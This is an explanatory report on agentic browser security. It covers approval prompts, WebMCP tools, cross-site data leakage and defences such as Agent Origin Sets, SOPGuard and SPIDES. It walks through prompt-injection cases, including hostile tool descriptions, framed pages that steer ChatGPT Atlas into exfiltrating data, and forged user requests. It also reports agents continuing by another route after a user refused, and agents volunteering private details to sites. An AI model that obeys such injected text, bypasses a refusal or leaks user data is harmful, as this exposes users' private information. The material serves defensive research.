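A dialogue in the agent's words can have the same weakness as one in the site's words. A model that has read "Keeps the delivery time you chose" may paraphrase it, and the user may then mistake the shop's claim for the agent's own finding. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends taking the tool, the data and the recipient from a trusted record instead of the agent's account. It also recommends that the software check again if the inputs change after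 the user has reviewed them.

### ChatGPT's site tools

According to OpenAI's help page on site tools, ChatGPT asks for permission before it interacts with a website, and OpenAI recommends using only sites the user trusts. This approval covers the site in general, so ChatGPT asks again before making purchases, deleting data, changing account permissions, sending messages or sharing personal information.

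The rules are strictest for sensitive information. ChatGPT explains what it will share, where it will send it and why, and asks for approval immediately before sending it, even if the user has already approved the site or the task. Instructions from a website or a tool can't count as the user's authorisation. If a tool requests information from outside the current page, ChatGPT asks the user to verify the request.

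ChatGPT reviews the safety of each call, checking the tool and the information it would receive, to prevent unauthorised data sharing and actions that don't match the user's request. OpenAI gives no error rates for this review, and Search Engine Journal cautions that the review doesn't guarantee a site or its responses are trustworthy.

OpenAI's help page does not explain how the address-bar menu distinguishes tools that read information from tools that make changes, but there is indirect evidence that ChatGPT uses the site's `readOnlyHint`:

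- For MCP servers, OpenAI's developer documentation says that publishers' annotations help ChatGPT choose its confirmation and safety behaviour.
- In September 2025, a developer noticed that ChatGPT's developer mode described all the tools on an MCP server as able to write. After the developer added hints to the read-only tools, ChatGPT described them as read-only.
- *WebMCP Site Tools* (2026), a post on an independent blog about OpenAI's Codex agent, reports that `readOnlyHint` allows a lighter review of website tools too.

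The first two items concern MCP servers, and the third is second-hand. OpenAI also supplies the browser, so it could inspect a page's code, although its help page describes no such check. Until OpenAI explains the indicator, users should treat "read" as the site's claim.

### Asking before a call or during it

Chrome for Developers' advice on `consequentialHint` and Google's advice to agent builders on confirmations both favour asking the user before calling the tool. The agent or browser controls what the user is asked, and the tool never runs if the user refuses.

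The draft's proposals instead let the page prompt the user while the tool is running. The original version was a function called `requestUserInteraction()`. At W3C's May meeting, Brandon Walderman gave the example of a tool that orders a product and shows the user a form partway through checkout. The agent receives only the final result and doesn't need to be told that the user was involved.

Letting the shop write the question works well if the shop is honest, because it knows its prices and delivery options better than the agent does. But this arrangement can't protect users from the shop, which can leave the question out. By the time the question appears, the shop's code also has whatever data the agent sent with the call.

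Victor Huang, a member of the group, objected that pushing developers towards the function would force a particular design on them, when the user might already have decided with the agent. The group had earlier discussed how to stop the site and the agent from both asking the user about the same action.

In June, Walderman (2026), in *Replace requestUserInteraction with requestUserInput*, proposed a new function with three modes:

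| Mode | How the user answers | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| `interactive` | In the page | A user at the browser |
| `form` | In a form that the agent displays from the tool's list of fields | A local or remote browser |
| `url` | At a separate web address | Sensitive steps such as logins and payments, with a local or remote browser |

The last two modes would help if the browser runs on a remote server and the user follows the task in a chat app. They differ in what the agent can see. In W3C's minutes from 11 June, Walderman says the answers to a form don't have to enter the model's context, but the agent software can still see them. With the `url` mode, a password or card number can bypass the agent altogether.

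Dominic Farolino was sceptical of both, since web pages already have forms and a tool can already send the user to another page. The group agreed to specify the `interactive` mode first and to keep discussing the others. The first version would therefore leave the question to the site.

Neither function is settled. Farolino didn't want unfinished interfaces in the draft and supported removing the old one until the group had a replacement. But Chrome's guidance from 1 September still describes `requestUserInteraction()` as part of the draft. In December, Johann Hofmann suggested that the specification could also require agents to get consent for some actions. He added that web standards don't mandate a specific interface, so each browser would probably still design its own dialogue.

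### Do people read approval prompts?

Research on older kinds of prompt is discouraging. In Hossain and colleagues' summary, few people notice or understand the permissions an app requests at installation, and many accept familiar-looking consent dialogues without much thought. How well browser warnings work depends strongly on their design.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of agent approvals. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command.

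Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early.

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. A shopper may also understand a purchase more easily than a tester understands a shell command. And Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for its own automated alternative.

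In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts probably concern safe commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some users may just prefer a different approach, but the contrast suggests that people engage more with a question about the overall task than with one about a single step.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file incidents involving agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. One prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. A prompt that gives only the name `order_status` also fails to show what the tool will do. Because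 the reports cover only incidents, they can't show how often prompts prevented harm.

An agent also shouldn't assume that someone who keeps clicking "Allow" has come to trust it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working.

### Does better information help?

Hossain and colleagues tested what an approval prompt should contain. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved the recipient and the filename is ordinary.

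The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four kinds of prompt. Each person judged six safe and six unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
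| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The second row is closest to the browser-built dialogue for shop.example. Adding the exact inputs was associated with 11.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals and about seven more seconds per decision. The fuller prompts had even fewer unsafe approvals, but people found them much more demanding and approved slightly fewer safe requests.

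The benefit of organising the facts around the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, this version led to an estimated 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals than the full log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, both versions led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. Each version had only 20 participants, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

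These participants were probably more alert than ordinary users because half the requests they saw were unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to everyday use, and far fewer of them refused it.

The prompts in the experiment also contained accurate facts, written as if a monitor had recorded the agent's steps. A browser could record how an agent assembled a file or which data it sent, but it could not add "this will cancel order 1182" to a prompt unless the shop disclosed the cancellation.

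### How often should an agent ask?

Users may approve a dangerous call out of habit if an agent asks about everything. An agent that rarely asks needs another way to decide which calls are safe, and for a website tool that may be the publisher's hint. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings for connected apps, which are separate from site tools. A user may be able to choose between always being asked, allowing reads, allowing low-risk actions and allowing everything. An "allow reads" setting for site tools would be open to abuse if it relied on the publisher's `readOnlyHint`.

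Software can make some of these decisions instead. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the company's test, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. But a classifier can often tell from a shell command what the command will do, whereas for a website tool it may have only the site's metadata and the agent's inputs. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

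A browser agent would do better to decide when to ask for approval based on facts the tool's publisher doesn't control. Looking up order 1182 needs no prompt if the shop already has the order number. A prompt is worthwhile if the same tool also requests the user's phone number, or if the browser is about to make a payment. The shop can't turn off these prompts with a hint. The policy would still miss a tool that quietly cancels an order using only the order number, so it reduces the agent's reliance on the shop's word but doesn't eliminate it.

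*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also tell users how easily they can undo an action, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult. For a purchase, though, the agent may have to rely on the shop's own returns policy.

The agent's software should also apply a refusal to the action itself, whichever tool or button the agent tries next. One practitioner interviewed for that study had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If a user declines a call to `complete_checkout`, the software should stop the agent from completing the same purchase by clicking the page's "Place order" button.

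## How does information leak from one site to another through an agent?

In ordinary browsing, a shop's page cannot read a mail page, but an agent can read both, keep their text in one context and then write to either site. Information can pass between the sites this way without either page breaking the browser's rules. An approval prompt can list the data the agent is about to send to shop.example, but the user may not realise that some of it came from an email.

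### Why the same-origin policy does not stop it

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, call the page that data comes from the source and the page that receives it the sink. If a script on the sink page `w_k` tries to read data from the source page `w_s`, the browser compares their origins:

`allow only if origin(w_k) = origin(w_s)`

The browser makes this comparison when a script requests the data, but an agent can carry the data to another site without any script requesting it. The browser lets the agent read the mail page because the user wants help with their mail. If the agent later types some of that text into a form at shop.example, or passes it to a tool, the shop's code receives it as ordinary input.

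The same-origin policy has never stopped people from copying information between sites. A user can copy an order number from an email into a shop's form, and that is not a violation because the user chose to do it. An agent can copy information in the same way, but its user may not have chosen what it copies.

Keeping an agent to one site would prevent these leaks but make many tasks impossible. Google's example is an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Text from a page also stays available after the agent leaves, because the agent's history records what it has read. In the WebMCP-Phalanx tests, an instruction remained effective after the browser layer had cleared the tool that returned it.

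### From a mail page to a tool call

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Find the order number for my lamp in my email, and ask the shop to deliver it by Thursday." The agent then takes these steps:

1. It opens mail.example, where the user is signed in. The page shows the shop's confirmation of order 1182 and a message from a hospital about the user's admission on Friday.
2. It adds the page's text to the model's context, including the hospital's message.
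3. It opens shop.example and adds the shop's tool metadata to the same context. One tool, `contact_support`, takes an order number and a free-text message.
4. The model writes the two inputs, and the browser passes them to the tool's function.

In the malicious version, an analytics script on the shop's page has registered `contact_support`. The tool's description tells agents to include the customer's recent correspondence with every request. The model follows this instruction and copies the hospital's message from mail.example, which the script cannot read itself, into the free-text input. The script's function then sends the message to the attacker.

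In the other version, the tool belongs to the shop and its description is accurate. It asks for any details that would help the support team, so the model includes a reason for the request:

```json
{
  "orderNumber": "1182",
  "message": "Please deliver by Thursday. The customer goes into hospital on Friday."
}
```

The shop's support records now contain information about the user's health, even though nobody attacked the user. The agent disclosed it because it was trying to help.

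A rule that compares only origins could not fix this call, because the order number and the hospital appointment both came from mail.example. The user wanted the agent to pass on the order number, so blocking all data from the mail page would make the task impossible, but allowing it all would let the appointment through.

### What seven agentic browsers can reach

An agent can leak data from one site to another only if it can read from the first and write to the second. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers for both abilities in late January and early February 2026. They put facts about an invented person, Alice, on pages from two domains. For example, they wrote on the main page that Alice liked cats, and on a page from the other domain, embedded in a frame, that she liked horses. They then asked the agent which animals Alice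 liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame.

| Agent | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types into a page at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
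| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The researchers managed to steal data only from ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. The user visited the attacker's page, which displayed a page from another site in a frame, and asked the agent for a summary. On that page, the attacker had placed instructions for the agent to include the framed content in the summary and enter the summary in a form. The form then automatically sent the summary to the attacker.

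The attack also worked in reverse, with a hostile frame taking text from the page around it. This is more worrying because the restrictions on framing and cookies that protect many sensitive sites do not prevent it, and advertisements routinely appear in frames on other companies' pages.

An attacker could use the agent to change another site as well as read from it, for example by submitting a form there. In a demonstration, Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can run JavaScript in any page, followed instructions from a framed page to alter the surrounding page, which came from a different origin. It did so only after the user had confirmed.

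Chat memory can carry false information between sites too. Near the end of the study, Comet could list animals from several pages the researchers had visited. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that an agent might similarly remember a false phone number from a phishing page and later give it to the user as the bank's real number.

### What an agent cannot do and what it declines to do

A "no" in the table records what an agent did, but the reason for it also matters. Firefox AI Mode received a page's text only when the user clicked a button to summarise the page. The prompt that Firefox generated and showed to the user did not include the embedded frame's text, so a malicious instruction on the page could not make the model reveal it.

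By contrast, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini could read frames and type into pages, but declined to follow the instructions on the researchers' test page. The models' refusal was the barrier, so a more persuasive instruction might succeed. In that case, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner put it, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

Copilot and ChatGPT Atlas in ordinary mode were harder to classify. Copilot consistently replied that it had found no sign of a frame, which suggests that Edge had not supplied the frame's content, but the researchers could not inspect Copilot's input. Atlas sometimes included framed text in early experiments but never in the final ones. That inconsistency suggests a restriction in the model.

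The injection tests were deliberately simple. In the basic test, the user asked the agent to carry out whatever actions the page specified, which few real victims would do. OpenAI rejected the researchers' report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That is a fair objection to treating the demonstration as a ready-made attack, but it does not address what the browser would allow once an injection worked.

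### Trail of Bits and its four trust zones

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, describes how a security firm combined several small failures into working attacks. The firm divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which includes the conversation history and the agent's software on the user's computer
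- third-party servers, such as those of the company that runs the model
- browsing origins, meaning the individual sites with the user's private data
- the external network, including attackers' websites and documents

Data that crosses between these zones without adequate control is a violation. The firm's four classes correspond to different directions of travel:

| Class | What happens | Example |
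|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted data enters the chat context | The agent reads the hostile description of `contact_support` |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a site enters the chat context | The agent reads the inbox |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat context changes the user's state on a site | The agent signs the user in to an attacker's account |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context leaves in an external request | The tool call carries the hospital's message to the attacker |

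Using injection alone, the researchers planted false information, getting an agent to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. By adding CTX_OUT, they extracted text from the conversation. When they also added CTX_IN, the agent fetched private data from a service where the user was signed in and sent it elsewhere. They also inferred a user's location from personalised search results.

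In another attack, an agent asked to summarise a page opened a login link hidden in it, which signed the user in to the attacker's account. Unlike in the usual theft, the user might then hand over the data themselves, by entering private information into an account they think is their own.

Limiting where the agent could send requests did not always prevent leaks. The researchers still got data out through address lookups for sites on the approved list and through search queries.

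One of the attacks involved only Instagram. A malicious direct message led the agent to take contact names or snippets of other messages from the same account. Even a perfect barrier between origins would not separate one Instagram user's text from another's.

Trail of Bits showed that such combinations worked on real agentic browsers. It gives no success rates, and it does not name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

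### How often agents leak with and without an attack

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark to measure the leaks. It uses ten kinds of source page, including email, banking and pharmacy pages, and five kinds of sink: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. In the main test, the agent first did a task involving private data on the source page, then an unrelated task on the sink page, which contained an attacker's request to disclose the data.

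The researchers tested five agentic browsers with six models, all since succeeded by newer ones. Every browser leaked data in some runs. The table gives the results for email data in the open-source browser BrowserOS with GPT-5.4. An automated attacker produced the refined instructions by revising earlier versions after observing how the agent responded.

| Sink page | Handwritten instruction | Refined instruction |
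|---|---|---|
| X | 27% | 62% |
| Reddit | 28% | 68% |
| Google Forms | 100% | 100% |

BrowserOS's system prompt already warned its model about prompt injection. Most of the pages were artificial, but the attacks also worked on saved copies of real pages. On these copies, handwritten instructions led the same browser and model to leak email data in 58% of runs on X and 97% on Google Forms.

These rates may be high partly because the private data is already in the agent's history, so the attacker only needs the agent to write it into the page. Newer models resist injected instructions better in their makers' own tests, so current rates may be lower.

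The study also tested for leaks without an attacker. The researchers embedded a source page in a frame on the sink page and had a user make an innocent request, such as asking the agent to write a summary of the whole page into a text box. BrowserOS leaked the framed data in every run with all three models. The agent did roughly what the user had asked, but the user had not asked it to move data between origins, and the site that received the summary could not have read the frame on its own.

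The researchers observed no leaks when the agent visited the source and sink as separate pages with no malicious text, which is some evidence against the helpful version of the lamp example. However, an agent has less reason to mention private data when commenting on a post than when a support tool asks for helpful details. The study counted a leak only when the data matched exactly, so it could have missed a paraphrase such as "the customer goes into hospital on Friday". It is therefore still unknown how often agents volunteer such details to a tool.

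### Attacks that do not need to fool the model

An attacker may also be able to take control of an agent through flaws in its software. Lee, Keum and colleagues tested two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions in *Site Isolation is Dead* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026). They are a different group from the researchers behind WebMCP-Phalanx.

Site isolation supports the same-origin policy by running different sites in separate processes. An attacker who exploits a bug to take over the process displaying their own site would normally need a second bug to escape that process and reach the user's bank or email.

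An agent can remove the need for the second bug. In these products, a trusted background process receives the user's request from a side panel and sends it to the model. It also accepts messages from the processes that display web pages. The researchers found that it did not check whether a supposed user request had come from the side panel.

They tried two attacks, assuming in both that the attacker had already taken over the process displaying a malicious page. The first sent forged user requests to the agent and worked on eight of the nine products. The exception was WebPilot, which could only read and summarise certain pages and had no riskier actions to exploit. The second attack read information that the products had stored, such as chat histories, email addresses and the keys that give access to a model, and worked on all nine.

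In one demonstration, the researchers used BrowserOS to open a test copy of a conference submission site, download the victim's paper and send its abstract to the attacker. In another, they read the victim's chat history from the Nanobrowser extension, then had the extension write a convincing phishing email and send it from the victim's Gmail account.

A better model would not necessarily prevent this, because the forged request arrives through the channel for the user's own instructions and the model has no reliable sign that someone else wrote it. The remedy is ordinary software engineering. The background process has to check who sent each message, which the browser already records.

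These attacks are harder than placing text on a page because the attacker must first compromise a page's process. The demonstrations used known bugs in an old version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built. But bugs that let an attacker run code in a page's process keep appearing. Lee and colleagues counted an average of at least one every two months between 2023 and 2025. Trail of Bits says many agentic browsers are weeks or months behind on Chromium's security updates.

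The study also suggests that prompt injection is less reliable for multi-step attacks. Injected text got BrowserOS to open an address the attacker chose in 89% of tests, and Nanobrowser in 52%, but attempts that needed several actions failed. Trail of Bits did get agents to perform several steps, so this limit seems to depend on the product and the attack.

### Which flaws have vendors fixed?

Among the products in these studies, only BrowserOS had a confirmed fix. After the researchers reported the flaws, its developers addressed them and redesigned the browser so that a local MCP server received the user's requests. Lee and colleagues found that this redesign introduced a new flaw, which was easier to exploit than the old one because a malicious web page could send forged requests to the server without exploiting a memory bug.

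| Finding | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Data theft through frames in ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI declined the report and has since discontinued Atlas |
| Similar access in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet | Google engaged with the researchers, Anthropic did not respond, and Perplexity declined the report |
| Forged requests and exposed storage in BrowserOS | The developers fixed the reported flaws, but the redesign had a similar one |
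| The same kinds of flaw in Vibe and the seven extensions | The researchers were still waiting for replies when they wrote the paper |
| Trail of Bits' attacks | The vendors declined coordinated disclosure |

The University of Washington, where Roesner and Kohlbrenner work, reported the responses from Anthropic and Perplexity. It also reported that there was no clear way to solve the problems while keeping the browsers' capabilities. Vendors may have made changes without announcing them. None of these studies covers the browser that OpenAI now offers in the ChatGPT desktop app.

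In the April 2026 update to their findings, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised users to be cautious with agentic features. They considered Brave, Edge and Firefox safer than the more capable agents. That ranking may have changed since, because a browser can lose this advantage once it can act on pages.

### A dress search that asks about pregnancy

A website tool can obtain private information without any hidden instruction, simply by listing it as an input. The WebMCP group calls this over-parameterization. In Huang's example, an ordinary dress search takes a size and a price, while a more intrusive version asks for other details as well:

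```text
get_dresses(size, price)
get_dresses(size, price, age, pregnant, location)
```

Suppose the user asks an agent to find a green dress for under £80 and says nothing else about themselves. The agent reads the list of inputs and looks for values to fill them. It may know the user's size and age from a stored profile, and their location from an earlier conversation. If it has recently read a pharmacy page with an order for prenatal vitamins, it may also infer that the user is pregnant. It sends all of this to a shop where the user might not have an account.

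Huang's slides assume that agents can have a user's identity, browsing history and payment details, and access context from several websites. The intrusive search depends on the same ability that makes an agent convenient. In an example from WebMCP's proposal, the user does not state a dress size, but the agent knows it and may convert it to European units for the site, which a user would probably welcome. The agent has to recognise that the search requires the user's size but usually not whether the user is pregnant.

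Even a few extra details can narrow down who an anonymous visitor is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 visitors are spread evenly across ten dress sizes, 50 ages and 100 districts. The average number of visitors who share all three is

`100,000 / (10 × 50 × 100) = 2`

Dividing people by size alone would have left 10,000 in each group. Real visitors are not spread evenly, and a site can often estimate a visitor's location from their network address, so the actual effect could be larger or smaller. Pregnancy is also sensitive information, whether or not it helps to identify anyone.

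Such a tool may describe its inputs accurately, and the request could be legitimate, since a shop might use the answer to include maternity dresses. If the input is marked as required, a call without it would not match the tool's schema, so the agent has to find a value, invent one, ask the user or give up. A careful agent would ask or use another method. An agent built to finish tasks with few interruptions may instead fill the gap from its context.

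The same method can reveal information about the user's computer. During a review of the WebMCP group's answers on privacy, one reviewer imagined a tool that requested the operating system, its version and the type of processor. An agent running on the user's computer could easily supply them. Another concern was that an agent could bring information from a user's normal profile into a private window, where the user expects sites to know less about them.

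### Does WebMCP make the leakage worse?

The WebMCP group wrote in its June 2026 security and privacy questionnaire that leakage between origins "exists independently of WebMCP" and is an inherent risk of agents that browse several origins. Farolino asked W3C's Technical Architecture Group to link to the questionnaire from its review. At that time, the draft specification's section on same-origin violations was still a note to be completed.

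The studies support the group on this point. The agents leaked private data by writing it into comments, forms and web addresses, which does not require WebMCP.

The questionnaire also states that WebMCP does not increase the danger of excessive input requests compared with tools elsewhere, but that comparison leaves out the user who would otherwise be looking at a page. In *Add security and privacy questionnaire* (victorhuangwq), the thread where the group reviewed its answers, one participant compared the agent to a person following a website's request to enter information in a form. Another replied that an agent could share the data semi-automatically, without the person explicitly doing so.

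If shop.example put a question about pregnancy in a visible search form, customers could notice it, refuse to answer and complain. With an imperative tool, the site can send the question to the agent without showing it on the page. A form-based tool is better in this respect if the form is visible, because people can see the same fields as the agent.

Structured inputs also make the data more useful to the site. A shop has to interpret a rambling message, but it can put `pregnant: true` straight into a customer database. The shop also doesn't have to write a persuasive injection, because a list of inputs is a normal request for information and the agent is supposed to fill it in.

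The benchmark results weakly suggest that requests in this form are effective. In ChatGPT Atlas, handwritten attacks led to a leak in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms and 12 of 30 on GitHub. A form, like a tool, gives the agent specific places to put information. However, the attacker could control a whole form but only a comment or similar text on GitHub, which may explain much of the difference. No study here compared the same site with and without WebMCP, so the size of any added risk is unknown.

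Structured inputs also help defenders, because software can flag a field called `pregnant` more easily than a health detail in a long free-text message. But a dishonest site could choose a vaguer name, such as `fit_profile`, and the `contact_support` tool legitimately needs a free-text field. Field names therefore help most with sites that openly ask for too much.

The group has not decided how much of this WebMCP should address. In the review thread, one participant suggested stating plainly that the interface's design did not defend against misuse of sensitive tools. Huang did not want to rule out future protections, and the participant replied that admitting the present gap would not rule them out.

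## Can a browser keep sites separate while an agent works across them?

To stop an agent from leaking data between sites, a browser could limit which sites the agent may use, keep the user signed out of most of them, or track where each piece of text came from. But many useful tasks require the agent to carry some information between sites.

Suppose a user asks an agent, "Compare the price of this lamp at shop.example and lights.example, then email my sister the result." Google gave a similar example, comparing prices on airline and hotel sites, when it launched auto browse, the agent in Chrome, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). For the lamp task, the agent has to take the two prices to mail.example, where the user is signed in, but it doesn't need to take anything from the mailbox to either shop.

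### Agent Origin Sets

Parker describes Google's design for Chrome, Agent Origin Sets, which keeps two lists of origins for each session, "read-only" and "read-writable". The agent can read from origins on both lists, but it can click and type only on the read-writable ones. The browser can keep the model from seeing content from any other origin, even in a frame inside a permitted page.

The model that plans the agent's actions proposes origins, and a separate gating function decides whether they are relevant to the task. The gating function never sees web content, so a page can't give it instructions directly. When the planning model proposes a new origin, or a page tries to send the agent to one, a variant of the User Alignment Critic checks its relevance before Chrome loads it. Because a URL can contain private data, a fixed rule also restricts the URLs the model generates to known, public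 ones.

The lists determine how many routes a leak could take. If the agent can read `R` origins and can also write to `W` of them, the number of routes from one origin to another is

`W × (R − 1)`

In the lamp task, if the shops are read-only and mail.example is read-writable, there are 1 × 2 = 2 routes, both of which the task needs. If all three sites are read-writable, there are 3 × 2 = 6 routes, including one from the mailbox to each shop.

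The smaller number may be hard to achieve, because an agent often must type into a shop's search box to find a product. Chrome's first version also tracked only the read-writable list. By August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described a limit to origins relevant to the task, without mentioning separate lists.

With either number of routes, if a tool description on shop.example contains an instruction to fetch the user's balance from bank.example, the gate should stop the agent from following it, since a bank has nothing to do with lamp prices. The gate would not stop a leak from mail.example to shop.example if both are read-writable. For example, the shop's tool could offer a discount in return for details from the user's inbox. Chrome would then depend on its other defences, such as the critic and the user's confirmation.

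The gate can also block legitimate work. It might reject lights.example as irrelevant or hide a price that the shop displays in another company's frame. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Google determines relevance and how well that decision withstands malicious input.

### How Chrome admits a new site

Chromium (2025) publishes the code that controls where the agent can navigate. As of June 2026, the checks ran in this order:

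1. An employer's policy can allow or block the destination outright.
2. A safety list can do the same.
3. If neither settles the matter, the agent can move freely within the current page's origin.
4. For any other origin, Chrome checks a list of sensitive sites, unless the user has already approved the origin.
5. If the site is sensitive, Chrome asks the user, or blocks the site if that prompt is switched off.
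6. If the site is not sensitive and the agent already has permission to visit it, the agent proceeds.
7. If the site is new, Chrome lets the agent through, asks the user, or asks the agent's own client software, depending on its settings.

The last step matters most for an unfamiliar shop such as lights.example. Under one setting, Chrome admits the shop without a relevance check. Another setting records the client's answer but lets the agent proceed even if the answer is no, presumably so that Google can measure refusals before enforcing them. A companion file from Chromium (2025) runs the checks only while a certain feature is on. The code doesn't show which settings Google uses for ordinary Chrome users.

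### Signed-out sessions

A browser can also protect the user's accounts by giving the agent a session without the user's logins. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser instance, where they can't use the user's cookies, history or stored data. If a task needs an account, the user signs in again for that task.

Brave's AI browsing feature keeps the agent's browsing separate from the user's by creating a new profile with its own cookies, logins and cache. An attacker who takes control of the agent therefore can't reach a bank account open in the user's main profile. Brave decided against asking for permission on each site, to avoid prompt fatigue. The feature has been available for early testing in all release channels since May 2026.

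The agent can usually compare lamp prices while signed out, although it may miss a member discount. It can't send the email until the user signs in to mail.example. If the user signs in using the agent's profile, the agent again has the inbox and both shops in one session. Separate cookies don't prevent a leak then, because the text from all three sites is in the same model context. Futurum Group's *Brave’s Browser Containers Raise the Bar for Privacy and Workflow Flexibility* describes the containers in Brave 1.92 as isolating cookies and storage by tab. An agent that used them would have the same limit.

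Splitting the task would help more. One signed-out session could collect the prices, and a second session with a fresh context could receive only the two prices and access to mail.example. The shops' text would then never share a context with the inbox. The first session must pass on the prices as numbers, not in a written summary, because a summary could carry an injected instruction into the second.

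Trail of Bits also proposes a stricter rule for an agent that keeps one context. The browser records the origin of every page or file that enters the chat, and the number of origins determines which requests the agent can make:

| Origins in the chat | Requests the agent can make |
|---|---|
| None | To any site |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Two or more | None |

The last row is there because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output. This rule would stop mailbox contents from leaking to a shop, but it would also end the lamp task early, because the agent couldn't even open lights.example after reading shop.example. The user would have to start a new chat for each site and copy the prices from one chat to the next.

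### Labels that record where text came from

Labels let the browser treat a price and a private message differently, even when both are in the same context. Wang and colleagues, who measured leaks in agentic browsers, also built a defence called SOPGuard. It labels everything the agent reads with the page's origin. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the model which earlier items it used, and the new text inherits all their labels:

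`origins(new text) = union of the origins of the items used`

Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares these labels with the page's origin and prompts the user if any differ. Attaching every origin in the agent's history to everything it writes would be simpler, but it would cause many needless prompts.

SOPGuard reduced the measured rate of violations to zero and made the agent only 2% to 6% slower, with no detectable loss of task performance. However, Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approved it, so this result doesn't show that users would refuse every harmful transfer. The accuracy of the labels also depends on the model. Labels from GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 closely matched human labels, scoring at least 0.955 on a scale from 0 to 1, but GPT-5.4-mini did worse. An attacker can try to mislead the model about its sources, although the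 attacks that Wang and colleagues tried had little success.

In the lamp task, SOPGuard would prompt the user before the agent copied the lamp's name from shop.example into the search box on lights.example, before it put the prices in the email, and before any text from the inbox reached a shop. The last prompt is the important one. It names the two origins, which is enough for the user to notice a problem, because they have no reason to send a shop anything from mail.example. The prompt would be less helpful with the earlier delivery request, because the order number and the hospital's message came from the same inbox.

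### Labels for parts of a page

An origin is a coarse label, because a shop's prices, its customers' reviews and the user's saved card can all come from one origin. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, label individual parts of a page instead. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label their own pages. One label records whether the operator vouches for the text, and the other records who may read it. If the user trusted shop.example and mail.example but not lights.example, the labels might be:

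| Text | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp's price on shop.example | Trusted | Anyone |
| Customer review on shop.example | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Saved card on shop.example | Trusted | The user and shop.example |
| Sister's address in the mail.example contacts | Trusted | The user and mail.example |
| Everything on lights.example | Untrusted | Anyone |

The agent's context starts out labeled trusted and public. SPIDES substitutes a placeholder for any text that would change this label. The agent can pass a placeholder to a second model that has no tools, and gets back another placeholder. It can also reveal the text, but its whole context then takes on the stricter label for the rest of the task.

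Before each action, SPIDES checks two conditions:

- `P_T`: neither the context nor the action's inputs contain untrusted text.
- `P_F`: the destination may read all the data in the context and the inputs.

Clicking, navigating or submitting a form on a trusted site requires `P_T`, since the user may have an account there. Typing without submitting, or any action on an untrusted site, requires either `P_T` or `P_F`. If an action fails its test, the agent has to ask the user. SPIDES always blocks tools that run arbitrary code.

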